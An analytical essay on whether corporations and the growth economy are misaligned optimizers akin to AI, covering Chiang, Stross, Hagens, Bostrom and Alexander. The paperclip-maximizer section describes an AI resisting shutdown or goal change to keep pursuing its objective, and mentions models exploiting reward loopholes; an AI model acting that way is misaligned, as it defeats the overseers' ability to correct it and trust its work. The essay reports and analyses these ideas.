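# The growth economy and the corporation as misaligned optimizers, and what AI adds to them

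## What is being claimed about the economy and AI?

Since about 2017, a number of writers have compared corporations, and sometimes the whole economy, to an artificial intelligence that people built and no longer fully control. The comparison is partly a criticism of business, but it is also an argument about AI. If powerful systems with inhuman goals have existed for centuries, then the runaway AI that some AI researchers warn about is less new than it sounds, and today's AI may matter mostly for what it does to serve those older systems.

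The most cited versions come from three writers. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, argued that technologists who imagine a superhuman machine that stops at nothing are describing their own companies. Charles Stross (2017), also a science fiction writer, told a computing congress in Leipzig that corporations are "very old, very slow AIs" and already behave like the machines people fear. Nate Hagens (2020), in *Economics for the future*, described the world economy as a "Superorganism", a single energy-hungry system that arises from billions of ordinary choices and is steered by nobody.

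This view contains three claims, which need different evidence. The first is that companies and economies are optimizers, and the second is that they are misaligned. The third, the amplification claim, is that AI mainly strengthens misaligned optimizers that already exist and does not introduce a new kind of risk. Readers tend to treat the three as one claim. The blog Boing Boing (2017), for example, introduced Stross's speech by grouping him with Chiang and the post's writer as people who see corporations as slow AIs.

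### Optimizers and objectives

An optimizer is a process that reliably pushes the world towards states that score higher on some measure, called its objective. The process doesn't need to have a mind. The objective could be profit, a country's output, or the score a computer program gets in training.

"Reliably" is the most important word in that definition, and Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* explains why. Flint defines an optimizing system as one that moves toward a small set of target states from a wide range of starting points, and continues to do so after being disturbed. A team of builders on a closed site with food, materials and a blueprint is an example. If someone knocks down a few walls overnight, the builders put them back, and the finished house still matches the blueprint. Moving billiard balls don't meet the definition, because nothing corrects for a nudge to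 one ball and they all come to rest somewhere else.

This definition is broad enough to include a ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley and a tree that keeps growing upwards after it loses some bark. The tree is the more useful comparison for an economy because, as Flint points out, it makes no sense to ask which part of a tree does the optimizing and which part undergoes it. So an economy could be an optimizer even though nobody runs it. Recovery from disturbance would be evidence that it is one. For example, a company that loses its main supplier looks for another, and if it fails to find one, a competitor takes over its customers.

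Optimizers also differ in strength. Flint adds a robot to the valley and gives it the job of getting the ball to the bottom. Gravity alone cannot get the ball past a barrier, but the robot can carry it over. The target is the same, but the system can now overcome obstacles that would once have stopped it. AI that strengthened a company without changing its goal would have much the same effect.

Some AI researchers define "optimizer" more strictly. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible plans or outputs for those that do well by an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap doesn't qualify, because although it keeps water in the bottle, its designer did the searching. By this standard, nobody could tell from a company's behaviour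 alone whether it is an optimizer. They would have to look at how it makes decisions, and an economy with no central planner seems unlikely to qualify. The comparison with AI mostly relies on the broad sense of the word. That makes it easier to defend but also less alarming than it sounds, since the broad sense includes harmless things such as a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley.

### The paperclip maximizer

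The standard example of an optimizer that goes wrong is the paperclip maximizer. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) imagined a superintelligence, an AI better than every human at every mental task, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Its programmers meant well but made a mistake in designing its goals, and it turns first the Earth, and then growing portions of space, into paperclip factories.

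A harmless-sounding goal can become dangerous when a very capable machine pursues it. "As many paperclips as possible" has no stopping point, so the machine never has enough metal, energy or land. People would eventually try to switch it off or change its goal. Either would mean fewer paperclips, so the machine has a reason to resist, and if it plans better than all its opponents, it could well win. Bostrom argues more generally that an agent whose top goal is X will not willingly turn itself into one that wants Y, because it would judge the change as a loss by its present goal. More resources and continued survival help with nearly any open-ended goal, a pattern that AI researchers call instrumental convergence.

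Bostrom used the paperclip scenario to illustrate that a highly intelligent system need not have humanlike motives, so the goal its designers choose matters enormously. The evidence from real systems is more modest. The Washington think tank CSIS notes in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* that studies have not shown any deployed frontier model (one of the most advanced) to have a lasting objective incompatible with human safety. Experiments have shown that some models learn to raise their reward by exploiting loopholes, sometimes disobeying instructions in ways that look strategic.

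Bostrom did not count corporations as superintelligences. He wrote that they can do things no single person could, but they are not integrated enough to count as one intellect, and in many fields they do much worse than an individual. A corporation could still be an optimizer with a bad objective. But comparing it to a paperclip maximizer captures only the machine's single-mindedness and omits the intelligence that makes it so hard to stop in Bostrom's story.

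### Misalignment without malice

A misaligned optimizer has an objective whose pursuit departs from what the people affected want, or from what is good for them. The term "misaligned" comes from AI research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on advanced AI, applies it to systems whose goals conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society. Misalignment arises partly because developers train a model on a mathematical objective that captures only part of what they want. For example, they may train it to predict the next word in a text when they want a product that gives accurate and helpful answers.

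The definition of misalignment is not limited to machines. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) extends the word to AI companies, on the ground that their goals conflict with those of communities they affect. Calling a company misaligned always requires saying with whom, because a firm can serve its shareholders faithfully and its neighbours badly. The two halves of the definition can also conflict, as when a tobacco company supplies smokers with something that they want but that is bad for them.

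Externalities are a very common source of misalignment, and economists had named them long before anyone worried about AI. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so does not enter its price.

A factory sells its product for 10 a unit, and making *q* units costs *q*²/2. Each unit costs more to make than the one before. The first costs 0.5, the fifth 4.5 and the tenth 9.5. An eleventh would cost 10.5 and sell for 10, so the owner stops at ten. Those ten units bring in 100 and cost 50, for a profit of 50.

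Now suppose that each unit also does 6 of harm to people who live downstream and have no part in the sale. For simplicity, assume buyers value each unit at exactly the 10 they pay, so they neither gain nor lose. Ten units then bring a profit of 50 but do 60 of harm, a net loss of 10, so everyone taken together would be better off if the factory had never opened.

Making some units is also better than shutting it down. Each unit is worth 10 to its buyer and does 6 of harm, so it is worth making as long as it costs less than 4 to produce. The net benefit of *q* units is 10*q* − *q*²/2 − 6*q* = 4*q* − *q*²/2, which is highest at *q* = 4.

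| Units made | Owner's profit | Harm to outsiders | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 32 | 24 | 8 |
| 8 | 48 | 48 | 0 |
| 10 | 50 | 60 | −10 |

The owner isn't malicious and may know exactly how much harm the factory causes. But cutting output from ten units to four would reduce the owner's profit by 18, while sparing other people 36 of harm. A cleverer owner pursuing profit would only settle on ten units more precisely. *Maximizing paper clips*, an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly, similarly argues that the software that runs financial markets is more dangerous when it works properly but maximizes the wrong thing than when it malfunctions. Changing the objective would help. If the owner had to pay 6 for every unit made, the most profitable output would be four, even if the owner still cared only about profit.

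Unlike the paperclip maximizer, which would continue until it had used up the universe, the factory stops at ten units because of rising costs. It would stop there even if the owner didn't care about the people downstream, but anything that made production cheaper would raise that limit.

The AI industry has externalities of its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a system that lets people create sexual images of someone without their consent. The harm to the victim is not included in the product's development costs. The report adds that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are spread across many people, delayed or hard to trace to their source.

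### How the claims come apart

If the factory in the example caused no harm but was otherwise the same, its owner would do the same sums and still make ten units, but ten would also be the best output for everyone, with a net gain of 50. The factory would be just as much an optimizer but would no longer be misaligned. So someone who believes that prices mostly reflect what people care about, and that law can deal with the exceptions, can agree that markets are optimizers without being alarmed. The economist Brad DeLong comes close to using the idea in this neutral way. *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies* (2025) treats corporations and professions as slow AIs, in the sense of social technologies that let societies coordinate on a large scale, which leaves open how well they serve people.

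One can also accept that companies are misaligned optimizers and still reject the amplification claim. In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, a reply to Chiang, the blogger Scott Alexander (2018) granted that capitalism and corporations are optimizers with inhuman aims, but denied that this is evidence about whether dangerous AI is coming. He observed that stars have a great deal in common with fusion power plants, including the mechanism, yet nobody concludes that stars are the real fusion power plants and that the future will therefore contain no fusion power. The reply works against any argument that rests on resemblance alone. It gives no positive reason to expect a superintelligence or to think that one would be dangerous, and those reasons have to come from arguments like Bostrom's.

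The amplification claim holds that AI strengthens existing optimizers and that it brings no new kind of risk. Evidence for one of these is easy to mistake for evidence for both. A company could use AI to pursue profit harder while the AI it builds develops an objective the company never intended. AI would then have amplified an old problem and also added a new one.

Chiang holds both parts. In 2017 he wrote that the doomsayers' fears are probably sincere but do not reflect a real threat. In a later essay, which the security writer Bruce Schneier excerpts in *Ted Chiang on the Risks of AI* (2023), he treated AI as a set of technologies sold to companies to cut costs, and asked how to keep it from doing harm on capital's behalf. Selling AI for this purpose is a good reason to expect amplification, but it has no bearing on whether something else might happen as well.

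Hagens makes the first two claims about the world economy as a whole. In his 2020 paper, he bases them on energy, debt and human behaviour, without relying on any thesis about AI. He remarks that a superorganism could in principle be superintelligent, but that ours is not. A reader can accept his entire account and still be undecided about the amplification claim.

Stross is harder to classify. He saw little sign that humanlike, self-directed AI was coming, and he thought corporations differ from the simple paperclip machine because they have several agendas at once. But he argued that the legal checks that already work poorly against corporations would work even worse against AIs that change too fast for the law to follow. This is amplification, because AI would speed up an existing danger. However, a danger that changes too fast for existing checks requires new ones, so it makes little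 practical difference whether it is called a new kind of risk.

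## Why did Ted Chiang and Charles Stross compare corporations to AI?

Chiang and Stross both made the comparison in December 2017, but for different purposes. Chiang wanted to explain why rich technologists fear superintelligence, and he concluded that the fear reveals more about their companies than about machines. Stross wanted to forecast what digital AI would do, and he used the history of the company as evidence. When a reader asked which of them had copied the other, Stross replied in the comments on the published text of his talk, *Dude, you broke the future!* (2018), that he had come across Chiang's essay halfway through writing it and had been writing about the subject since 2010.

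### Earlier versions

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and animals), made the comparison decades before Chiang and Stross, in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, first published in 1950. He warned that a machine that learns might not decide as its owners would have, and that people who hand it a decision without knowing how it works are still responsible for the result. He then extended the warning to organisations, including government bureaus, large laboratories, armies and corporations. He argued that people who serve an organisation as "cogs and levers and rods" are parts of a machine, and that it matters little that the parts are flesh and blood. He illustrated the danger with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a charm grants a couple's wish for £200 as compensation for their son's death at work.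 Wiener thought both kinds of machine were dangerous, and did not use either to play down the other.

In his 2010 post "Invaders from Mars", Stross was trying to explain why so many people feel that voting changes nothing, according to Peter Frase's *Marx's Theory of Alien Nation* (2010). Stross argued that corporations first gained legal standing as persons and then captured the democratic process through corruption and bribery. He called the corporation a "hive organism" that does not share human priorities. He compared corporations to invaders from space, writing in a passage reproduced by the blog Futurismic (2010) that we live "in the aftermath of an alien invasion".

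Futurismic printed a counterpoint from the economist Paul Krugman, who saw greedy individuals rather than hive minds at work in the 2008 financial crisis. At firms such as Lehman and AIG, he argued, these people used the corporate form to enrich themselves and often brought the company down in the process. This is a problem for the comparison, because a company whose managers are looting it is not pursuing its own survival. One reader answered that the corporate form was what let such people gather so much money and power, since colleagues rarely challenge them. That reply preserves the criticism of corporations, but it treats the company as a tool that people use rather than an alien with its own plans.

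Two weeks before Stross's post, the statistician Cosma Shalizi argued in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010) that the singularity, the point at which technological change outruns all prediction, had already happened. He identified it as the industrial revolution and said it was over by the end of 1918. Stross had also compared AIs to corporations in his earlier novel *Accelerando*, where hostile AIs descended from trading systems drive humanity out of the inner solar system by outcompeting it economically.

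### Chiang's essay

Chiang starts with Elon Musk, who told US state governors in 2017 that AI threatened the existence of civilisation. Musk's example, a variant of the paperclip maximizer, was an AI built to pick strawberries. As it redesigns itself to pick more of them, it might decide that the best plan is to destroy civilisation and turn the Earth's whole surface into strawberry fields. Chiang argues that technologists find this odd story convincing because they already know entities that behave this way, such as tech startups that aim to grow exponentially, destroy their competitors and end up with a monopoly.

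Chiang thinks nothing in the idea of superintelligence requires this behaviour. The idea is so vague that one could just as well picture a kindly genie, or a mathematician absorbed in proofs that no human can follow. He therefore looks for an explanation in the people who chose to picture a ruthless machine.

Chiang argues that the strawberry picker and the company both lack insight. In psychology, insight means awareness of one's own condition, as when someone with a mental illness knows that they are ill. Chiang uses the word more broadly, for the ability to notice patterns in one's own behaviour and ask whether the present course is a good idea. Nearly every adult has done this, and he used to find it strange that a machine able to solve problems beyond any human would be unable to do it. He then concluded that corporations can't do it either. The people who run them are presumably capable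 of insight, but capitalism doesn't reward them for it and pushes them to replace their own judgement of what is good with the market's.

When companies lack insight, people expect government to control them from outside. Chiang thinks both companies and runaway AI lack this control too. People in technology had treated the internet as beyond the reach of government since John Perry Barlow's manifesto of 1996, and people who worry about runaway AI assume that nobody could switch the machine off. His example is Uber, which wanted more drivers with new cars, so it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and then deducted the payments from their earnings. He finds it ironic that technologists discuss how to align a superintelligence with human goals when society made no such effort with Facebook and Amazon.

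Chiang thinks the fear of AI is sincere rather than a trick to distract the public, since Mark Zuckerberg would have gained from such a distraction and yet was complacent about AI. He takes the fear to be a projection. Billionaires expect a superintelligence to stop at nothing because that was their own attitude, and so they have created "a devil in their own image". He ends by asking for the machines to "wake up", meaning that companies should recognise the consequences of what they do. They needn't give up capitalism, only rethink how they practise it.

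The step about insight is the weakest part of this argument. An AI could understand that nobody wants a planet of strawberries and still carry on, because it would judge the plan by the number of strawberries. In Chiang's own account of companies, managers can step back and reflect, but this makes little difference because the market rewards something else. Insight might make just as little difference to what a machine does. His remedy has the same problem, since on his description a company that gained insight and gave away market share would lose out to one that hadn't.

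### Alexander's reply, and what Chiang was attacking

Scott Alexander accepts more of the comparison than his mocking tone suggests. In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, he puts companies and future superintelligences in a natural category of non-human optimizers, along with evolution, which optimizes for reproductive fitness, and politics, which optimizes for electability. He also has a better account of the missing insight. The people who make up Facebook know that people enjoy seeing their friends offline, so in a sense the company knows it too, but it has no incentive to act on the knowledge. Alexander expects a superintelligence to be in much the same position, so for him the likeness makes the strawberry story more believable.

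With his remark about stars and fusion power plants, Alexander challenges the step from "AI would resemble capitalism" to "the fear of AI is absurd". He also objects to the diagnosis of projection. As a psychiatrist, he is reluctant to conclude that a patient is projecting unless he knows them very well, because doing so makes it easy to dismiss a true complaint. He gives the example of a patient who says that her husband hates their children. An amateur therapist suggests that she is the one who unconsciously hates them, but the husband turns out to be abusing them. Alexander invents a few more projections to show how easy they are to make up. One is that Watson and Crick imagined DNA as two intertwined strands because they worked closely together. This sounds plausible but has no bearing on the shape of DNA.

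Alexander also says Chiang has the history wrong. The worry about superintelligence came from Bostrom at Oxford and from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and the philosopher David Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking endorsed it before Silicon Valley's billionaires did. Bostrom had described his paperclip machine fourteen years before Chiang's essay. Musk's business habits might explain why he found the idea convincing, but they can't explain why Bostrom thought of it, and the danger could still be real.

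Several of Alexander's readers told him he had missed the point. One, posting as komponisto, took Chiang to be saying that capitalism is dangerous for the same reasons that billionaires think AI is dangerous. That would not be an argument that AI is safe. A Salon article, *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization* (2017), had interpreted the essay the same way when it was published, and its headline named "predatory capitalism" as the destroyer.

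Most of the essay fits this reading. Nearly all Chiang's examples are companies, and he addresses his closing appeal to companies. He worries most about the market power of Google, Facebook and Amazon, which escape antitrust action because they don't raise prices for consumers. But Chiang also makes claims about AI. He denies that the doomsayers' fears reflect a real threat, and he writes that nobody needs to worry about DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. He has just discussed AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that became the world's best Go player in days by playing against itself, and he takes comfort from how little its methods would help a robot cook scrambled eggs.

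So Alexander is right about what Chiang asserted, even though the defenders correctly describe what Chiang cared about. The essay offers little direct support for the assertion beyond the state of robotics in 2017 and the vagueness of the word "superintelligence". The vagueness doesn't help because, as another commenter on Alexander's post saw, if a superintelligence could take any of a billion forms, it would be rash to assume that people could live safely alongside most of them. Chiang could have left out the denial without weakening his case against the companies.

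### Chiang after 2017

Alexander had promised to answer an argument about AI itself if Chiang ever made one, and Chiang did in 2021, in the *New Yorker* essay "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter". A University of Notre Dame news item by Kristian Olsen, *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, describes the essay's target as the "intelligence explosion", in which AI programs design better and better versions of themselves without end. Chiang argued that the idea looks less plausible the more closely one examines its assumptions. Two years later he told TIME that a self-improving computer was an interesting idea for a story, but that he found it "jarring" to hear people discuss it as a real prospect. Whether he is right depends on how well AI systems can do AI research, and the behaviour of corporations is no evidence about that.

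In an interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, also in 2021, Chiang said more broadly that most fears about technology are best understood as fears of how capitalism will use technology against us. The 2017 essay made a similar argument, but it was about the fears of billionaires who saw their own conduct in an imaginary machine. In the interview, the fear belongs to the people whom the technology will be used against, and it is reasonable. Someone who takes this view doesn't have to call the fear of AI a delusion, but does have to say more exactly what there is to be afraid of.

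Chiang explained how the harm would come about in a later *New Yorker* essay, "Will A.I. Become the New McKinsey?" (2023). McKinsey is a management consultancy, and for Chiang it stands for expertise that raises a company's profits while harming other people. In the passage that Bruce Schneier reproduces in *Ted Chiang on the Risks of AI*, he imagines a completely obedient AI that keeps checking whether it has understood its instructions. He argues that it could still do as much harm as McKinsey, because a company could instruct it to do harmful things. Building an AI that offers only socially beneficial solutions would not be enough either. It would be like trying to defeat McKinsey by founding a consultancy that gives only such advice. Large companies would still hire McKinsey, because its advice does more for shareholder value.

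This is a much better argument than the one about projection. It rests on what customers will choose to buy, so it doesn't depend on companies resembling machines or on any opinion about superintelligence. It assumes that companies are free to buy whichever AI they prefer, and a law that bound them all equally would weaken the argument. Chiang himself hopes for larger economic reform. TIME reports his view that without such reform, AI threatens to increase inequality and weaken workers.

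### Stross's forecast

Stross came to the comparison as a novelist who was finding the near future harder to predict. For a story set ten years ahead, he used to assume that 90% of the future was already here, 9% was predictable from known trends and 1% would be a complete surprise. By 2017 he had raised the share of surprises to 5%. He rejected an approaching singularity as the explanation and looked to history for patterns that repeat too slowly for anyone to remember. He argued that corporations were already a form of artificial intelligence, invented between 1553 and 1844. The later date is the year of the British Joint Stock Companies Act, which let people register a company as a separate legal person for a fee.

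Stross considers a company an AI because people made it and it pursues goals. It can replace its staff much as a body replaces cells. Even the chief executive can be replaced, as happened to the film producer Harvey Weinstein a couple of months before Stross's talk. Companies also have a life cycle, which has been getting shorter. A typical member of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, lasted 60 years in the 1950s and less than 20 by the time of the talk.

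Stross gives several answers to what a company maximizes. Going by their products, Tesla is a battery maximizer and SpaceX maximizes the payload it puts into orbit. All companies also share the goal of bringing in revenue, since one that makes no money goes bust or is taken over by a competitor. Stross recognises this as instrumental convergence and compares making money to breathing. He also says Musk's companies maximize the return to shareholders, even if they "cook the planet" in the process. These goals can conflict. A company that sells batteries below cost may increase its output and revenue while its shareholders lose money. Stross allows for this by giving companies several agendas at once, including those of whoever is in charge. This is more realistic than a single goal, but it makes the company a less clear example of an optimizer.

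Stross gives a more developed account of how companies reshape the rules around them. Mass motoring needs petrol stations, pipelines and access to oil. It also brings jaywalking laws and suburbs built for drivers, which put buses and trams at a disadvantage. Companies pay lobbyists, and sometimes pay bribes, to get the laws they need. Stross thinks the car industry begins to look like a paperclip maximizer only when taken together with the oil companies, road builders and insurers. About 1.25 million people a year die in road accidents as a side effect. He also credits regulation for seat belts, crumple zones and cleaner engines, so his own example shows outside control working fairly well.

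Stross describes two ways in which such control fails. One is regulatory capture, where an industry comes to control its own regulator, often because few others understand the business. Ajit Pai, a former lawyer for the telephone company Verizon, headed the US communications regulator when it voted to abolish net neutrality rules. The other is regulatory lag. The European Union's rule requiring websites to display cookie notices arrived in 2011. Stross thinks it would have been a good idea in 1993 or 1996, but by 2011 websites had other ways to track their visitors. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, had estimated that it went through five years of change in every calendar year, so a delay of 15 to 18 years amounts to 75 to 90 years of change.

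Stross connects the old AIs, corporations, to the new ones through the law's lag behind technology. The lag depends on how fast a technology changes compared with the law, so if software changes faster than companies do, the law will fall further behind. This argument doesn't require companies and software to be alike in any deeper way, so Alexander's objection to arguing from resemblance doesn't apply.

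Stross based his more specific predictions on the web's business model. He thought the great mistake of 1995 was to pay for the public web with advertising. Advertisers compete for attention, and each person has only 168 hours of it a week, so they need to learn what each person will look at. People look at threats and horrors as readily as at pleasant things, and the software that selects posts for Facebook or Twitter exploits this. Stross expected the competition for attention to produce political propaganda aimed at individual voters, fake video that almost anyone could make, apps designed to be addictive, and finally an app that would reward its users for attacking members of a hated group nearby.

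Stross was right about fake video, which almost anyone could make before the decade he allowed was over. His evidence on propaganda was weaker because it relied on the powers of the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, which the first commenter on the talk suspected was a "ramshackle scam". The mob app is the least convincing of the four. Stross insists that its developer would not be an extremist, "just a paperclip maximizer doing what it does", but another commenter asked what company wants its users to attack people. Someone replied that arms manufacturers and prison owners profit from violence, which is true but doesn't show that an app developer would.

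### How far Stross agrees with Chiang

Boing Boing credited Stross with Chiang's theory that tech leaders project a fear of their own businesses onto computers. Stross touches on this idea in the talk when he calls Musk's alarm "mirror-blind", but he builds little on it. He also explains belief in the singularity by its origins, saying that it is reinvented Christianity and that if something looks like a religion, it probably is one. This explanation is open to the same objection as Chiang's, since a forecast can sound like a prophecy and still come true. By 2023 he was giving such explanations more weight. The blog post *Science Fiction Is Not a Manual for the Future* (2023) reports a talk in Stuttgart in which he warned against relying on the ideas of twentieth-century science fiction. He described that month's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park as a collision between the hype of AI marketers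 and the "obsession" of the Rationalists, the online community around Yudkowsky.

Stross himself feared something more ordinary. In a talk at the University of Edinburgh, *Artificial Intelligence: Threat or Menace?* (2019), he predicted opaque systems that would absorb society's unspoken prejudices and make decisions that people could hardly question. The threat was "computer says no" with no right of appeal, an experience already familiar from large bureaucracies.

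The same talk contains his best explanation of why the history of companies should be a guide to AI. A Boeing 787 has about six million parts, and no engineer could design one alone, but Boeing developed a process for designing, testing, building and maintaining the aircraft that doesn't rely on any single person. In the extract preserved in the blog post *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Stross likens the company to the Chinese Room, the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in the language by following a rulebook. Stross concludes that Boeing has no mind "as such" but functions as a rule-based AI, and that it becomes more efficient when it replaces fallible people with machines.

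If that is right, automation changes a company's parts but not its purpose. This is a very pure form of the amplification claim, and it assumes that the new parts have no purposes of their own. Krugman's bankers are a reason to doubt that this was true even when the parts were people.

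## What does Nate Hagens mean by the economic superorganism?

Stross describes companies as slow AIs. Nate Hagens applies a similar idea to the world economy, which, unlike a company, has no directors who can change its course. Hagens is an ecological economist, so he treats the economy as part of the natural world and bound by its limits. In his 2020 paper, he tries to explain how ordinary wants, linked by money and supplied with cheap fuel, produce a constant search for more energy. He takes the word "superorganism" from biology, where it describes colonies of ants, bees or termites that behave in some ways like one animal.

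### From evolved drives to a global economy

Hagens starts his account with the evolved mind. People seek the feelings that went with success in their ancestors' lives, such as comfort, excitement and the respect of others, rather than consciously trying to leave as many descendants as possible. Respect depends on comparison, so the desire for it never runs out. If everyone's income doubles, nobody's rank changes. Hagens cites research in which income rank predicted people's life satisfaction but absolute income did not. In a small band, a person could earn status by providing food or telling stories, but people now compete for it with cars, homes and holidays, which take far more energy.

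The desire for novelty has no natural stopping point either. According to Hagens, a brain scan of a trader making a winning trade looks much like that of a chimpanzee finding a nut. The chimpanzee eventually gets full, but the trader has no similar signal to stop. People are also impatient. In an experiment he cites, 75% of people chose fruit over chocolate when planning a snack for the following week, but 70% chose chocolate for the same day.

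These drives are at least 300,000 years old, and for most of that time people lived in small roaming bands without economic growth, so the drives can't explain growth by themselves. Hagens puts the turning point about 11,000 years ago, when the climate grew warmer and steadier and people in at least seven places took up farming independently. Farming produced more food than the group needed at once. This surplus fed people who grew none, such as priests and soldiers, and societies began to organise themselves around increasing it. Hagens quotes the writer Ronald Wright on the Spanish conqueror Cortés, who landed in Mexico and found kings, law courts, markets and armies, although the civilisations of Spain and Mexico had developed separately for 15,000 years or more. If similar institutions arose twice without contact, they probably didn't depend on the choices of one particular culture.

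Money later replaced grain as the measure of surplus. Grain rots and granaries fill up, so a farmer eventually has reason to stop storing it, but a bank balance has no such limit. Hagens calls money a claim on energy because every good or service takes energy to provide. He admits in a footnote that this is simplified, because money is also a claim on materials and many other things.

Fossil fuels removed another limit. A society that runs on crops, wood, wind and animals depends on each year's sunlight. Coal and oil are a store that people can use up as fast as they can dig and pump. Credit lets them use it sooner. Hagens imagines an oil field whose owner borrows money to drill expensive wells earlier than would otherwise be possible. Production rises for a while and then falls more steeply, because the loan brought production forward without adding any oil. He thinks whole economies do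 the same, though his evidence for how tightly energy and debt constrain growth is more disputed than the mechanism.

The last part of the mechanism is "downward causation", a term from the psychologist Donald Campbell. It means that the larger system arises from its members' behaviour and also shapes it. For example, someone who would be happy without a car may need one anyway, because shops and jobs are located to suit people who drive. When she buys one, she adds to the demand for roads and petrol, which makes it a little harder for the next person to live without a car. This doesn't require a mind above the people involved, just as a traffic jam slows down every driver in it but consists only of drivers. In a later talk, *The Superorganism and the Self*, Hagens (2024) called the relationship a "recursive dance", in which the system affects individuals and their experiences together affect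 the system.

### Starlings and the three rules

To explain how a system can have a direction without a leader, Hagens compares the economy to a murmuration, the shifting cloud that tens of thousands of starlings form in the evening sky. No bird directs it. Each one does what its neighbours do, avoids getting too close to them and flies towards the centre. Hagens suggests that most modern people also follow three simple rules:

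1. Work with other people, in families, companies or nations, to acquire a financial surplus.
2. Behave in ways that the culture approves of.
3. Spend the surplus on comfortable or enjoyable things, again within what the culture accepts.

Suppose a nurse takes extra shifts to pay for a new kitchen. The builder who fits it spends his earnings on a flight to Spain. The airline's planes are full, so it borrows money to buy another. All of them have earned and spent money in ordinary ways, and the world now burns more fuel, though none of them intended it.

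The three rules explain why money circulates, but not why the economy grows. People could follow them while earning the same amount every year and spending it on the same comforts. Growth also requires the rest of the mechanism. The nurse wants something else once her neighbours have new kitchens too, because hers no longer impresses anyone. Credit lets the airline expand before it has earned the money, and cheap fuel makes the flights affordable.

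The starling rules come from a computer model that Craig Reynolds published in 1987. Reynolds could test them by running the program and seeing whether the simulated birds formed a flock. Hagens doesn't run a model of his own rules, so his claim that they produce growth rests on how plausible it sounds. The comparison is also imperfect because the starling rules keep the flock together without sending it in any particular direction, while the economy he describes always moves towards greater energy use. The analogy shows that order doesn't need a planner, but the economy's direction has to come from the drives, the money and the fuel.

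The second rule leaves room for change because what a culture approves of can vary widely. Hagens cites a Tibetan monk for whom comfort may mean sitting quietly on a wooden bench all day. If most people admired that life, the same three rules would produce a far smaller economy. He notes that people who reject consumerism have so far had a negligible effect on global energy use, but he doesn't rule out that they may still help redirect the system.

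### Five hundred billion workers

Hagens' best-known calculation is meant to show how much the economy depends on fossil fuels. He assumes that a barrel of oil can do about 1,700 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of work and that a manual labourer does about 0.6 kWh a day. A barrel then equals 2,833 days of labour, or just over 11 years at 250 working days a year. He also assumes that people may be 2.5 times as efficient as machines at turning energy into work, which cuts the figure to about 4.5 years. This adjustment is needed because 1,700 kWh is roughly the heat from burning a barrel, and engines waste much of that heat.

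Hagens estimates that the coal, oil and gas the world used in 2018 were equivalent to 110 billion barrels of oil. At 4.5 years of human labour per barrel, that equals a year's work by about 500 billion people, compared with some 4 billion actual workers. He calls this extra labour fossil "armies", and says people have paid to extract the fuels but never for their creation.

The number of barrels looks too high. Hagens also says that the world economy ran on a constant 17 trillion watts, over 80% of it from fossil fuels. That comes to about 149 trillion kWh a year, or the equivalent of 88 billion barrels of oil from all energy sources. An 80% fossil fuel share would be about 70 billion barrels, which would give an army of roughly 315 billion workers. This is still almost 80 times the human workforce, so the correction hardly affects his point.

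More seriously, Hagens compares amounts of energy and calls the result labour. His example of a dairy shows how different the two can be. Milking one cow by hand takes 120 hours a year. With a semi-automatic machine, it takes 27 hours and 1,100 kWh of electricity. By the method he used for the barrel, 1,100 kWh equals 1,833 days of labour. But the machine saves only 93 hours, which is less than 12 eight-hour days. The method therefore exaggerates the labour saved by a factor of about 160. If the whole economy were like this dairy, the estimate of 500 billion workers would fall to about 3 billion.

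One dairy can't represent the whole economy, but Hagens says that machines typically need hundreds or thousands of calories of fuel to replace one calorie of human effort. His main point is that this waste is profitable. At 5 cents per kWh, the electricity for the milking machine costs $55 a year, and the 93 hours it saves would be worth $465 at the $5 an hour that he assumes for a person milking by hand. The machine also costs money, but these savings help explain why a farmer would buy one, and why a large rise in energy prices would hurt industries that rely on replacing labor with cheap energy.

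The comparison also covers only physical work. A labourer digging a ditch decides where to dig and notices water pipes, and oil can't replace that judgement. Some fuel doesn't replace labour at all, because it heats furnaces for steel and cement, which no number of people could do by hand. Other fuel powers things that nobody would pay human workers to do, such as carrying a family across an ocean. Hagens accepts part of this criticism. He rejects the theory that all economic value comes from energy, and says that a country without factories and skilled workers could burn any amount of oil and coal and still produce little.

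### Mindless, hungry and changeable

Hagens says our superorganism is not superintelligent. He compares it to a brainless amoeba that moves by tropisms, which are automatic responses that carry an organism towards or away from something. He denies that billionaires, politicians or a secret group control the economy. The superorganism can't plan ahead either, so it keeps moving towards more growth even where a deliberate planner would save some of the remaining fuel to build a renewable energy system.

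The superorganism does damage because it can't foresee anything, which makes it almost the opposite of Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, which is dangerous because it foresees obstacles and plans around them. More intelligence might make the superorganism better at finding fuel, but might also let it detect that the fuel is running out.

Hagens also writes that the superorganism has its own "survival instincts" that override the people who make it up, and he calls it a "thing-in-itself", a phrase borrowed from Kant. Neither idea follows from the starling model. Three rules about earning and spending can explain why an economy tends to expand, but evidence of a survival instinct would have to come from how the economy responds to threats. His clearest example is the 2008 financial crisis, when central banks and governments responded with guarantees, very low interest rates and new money. But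 the economy recovered because identifiable people in those institutions decided to rescue it.

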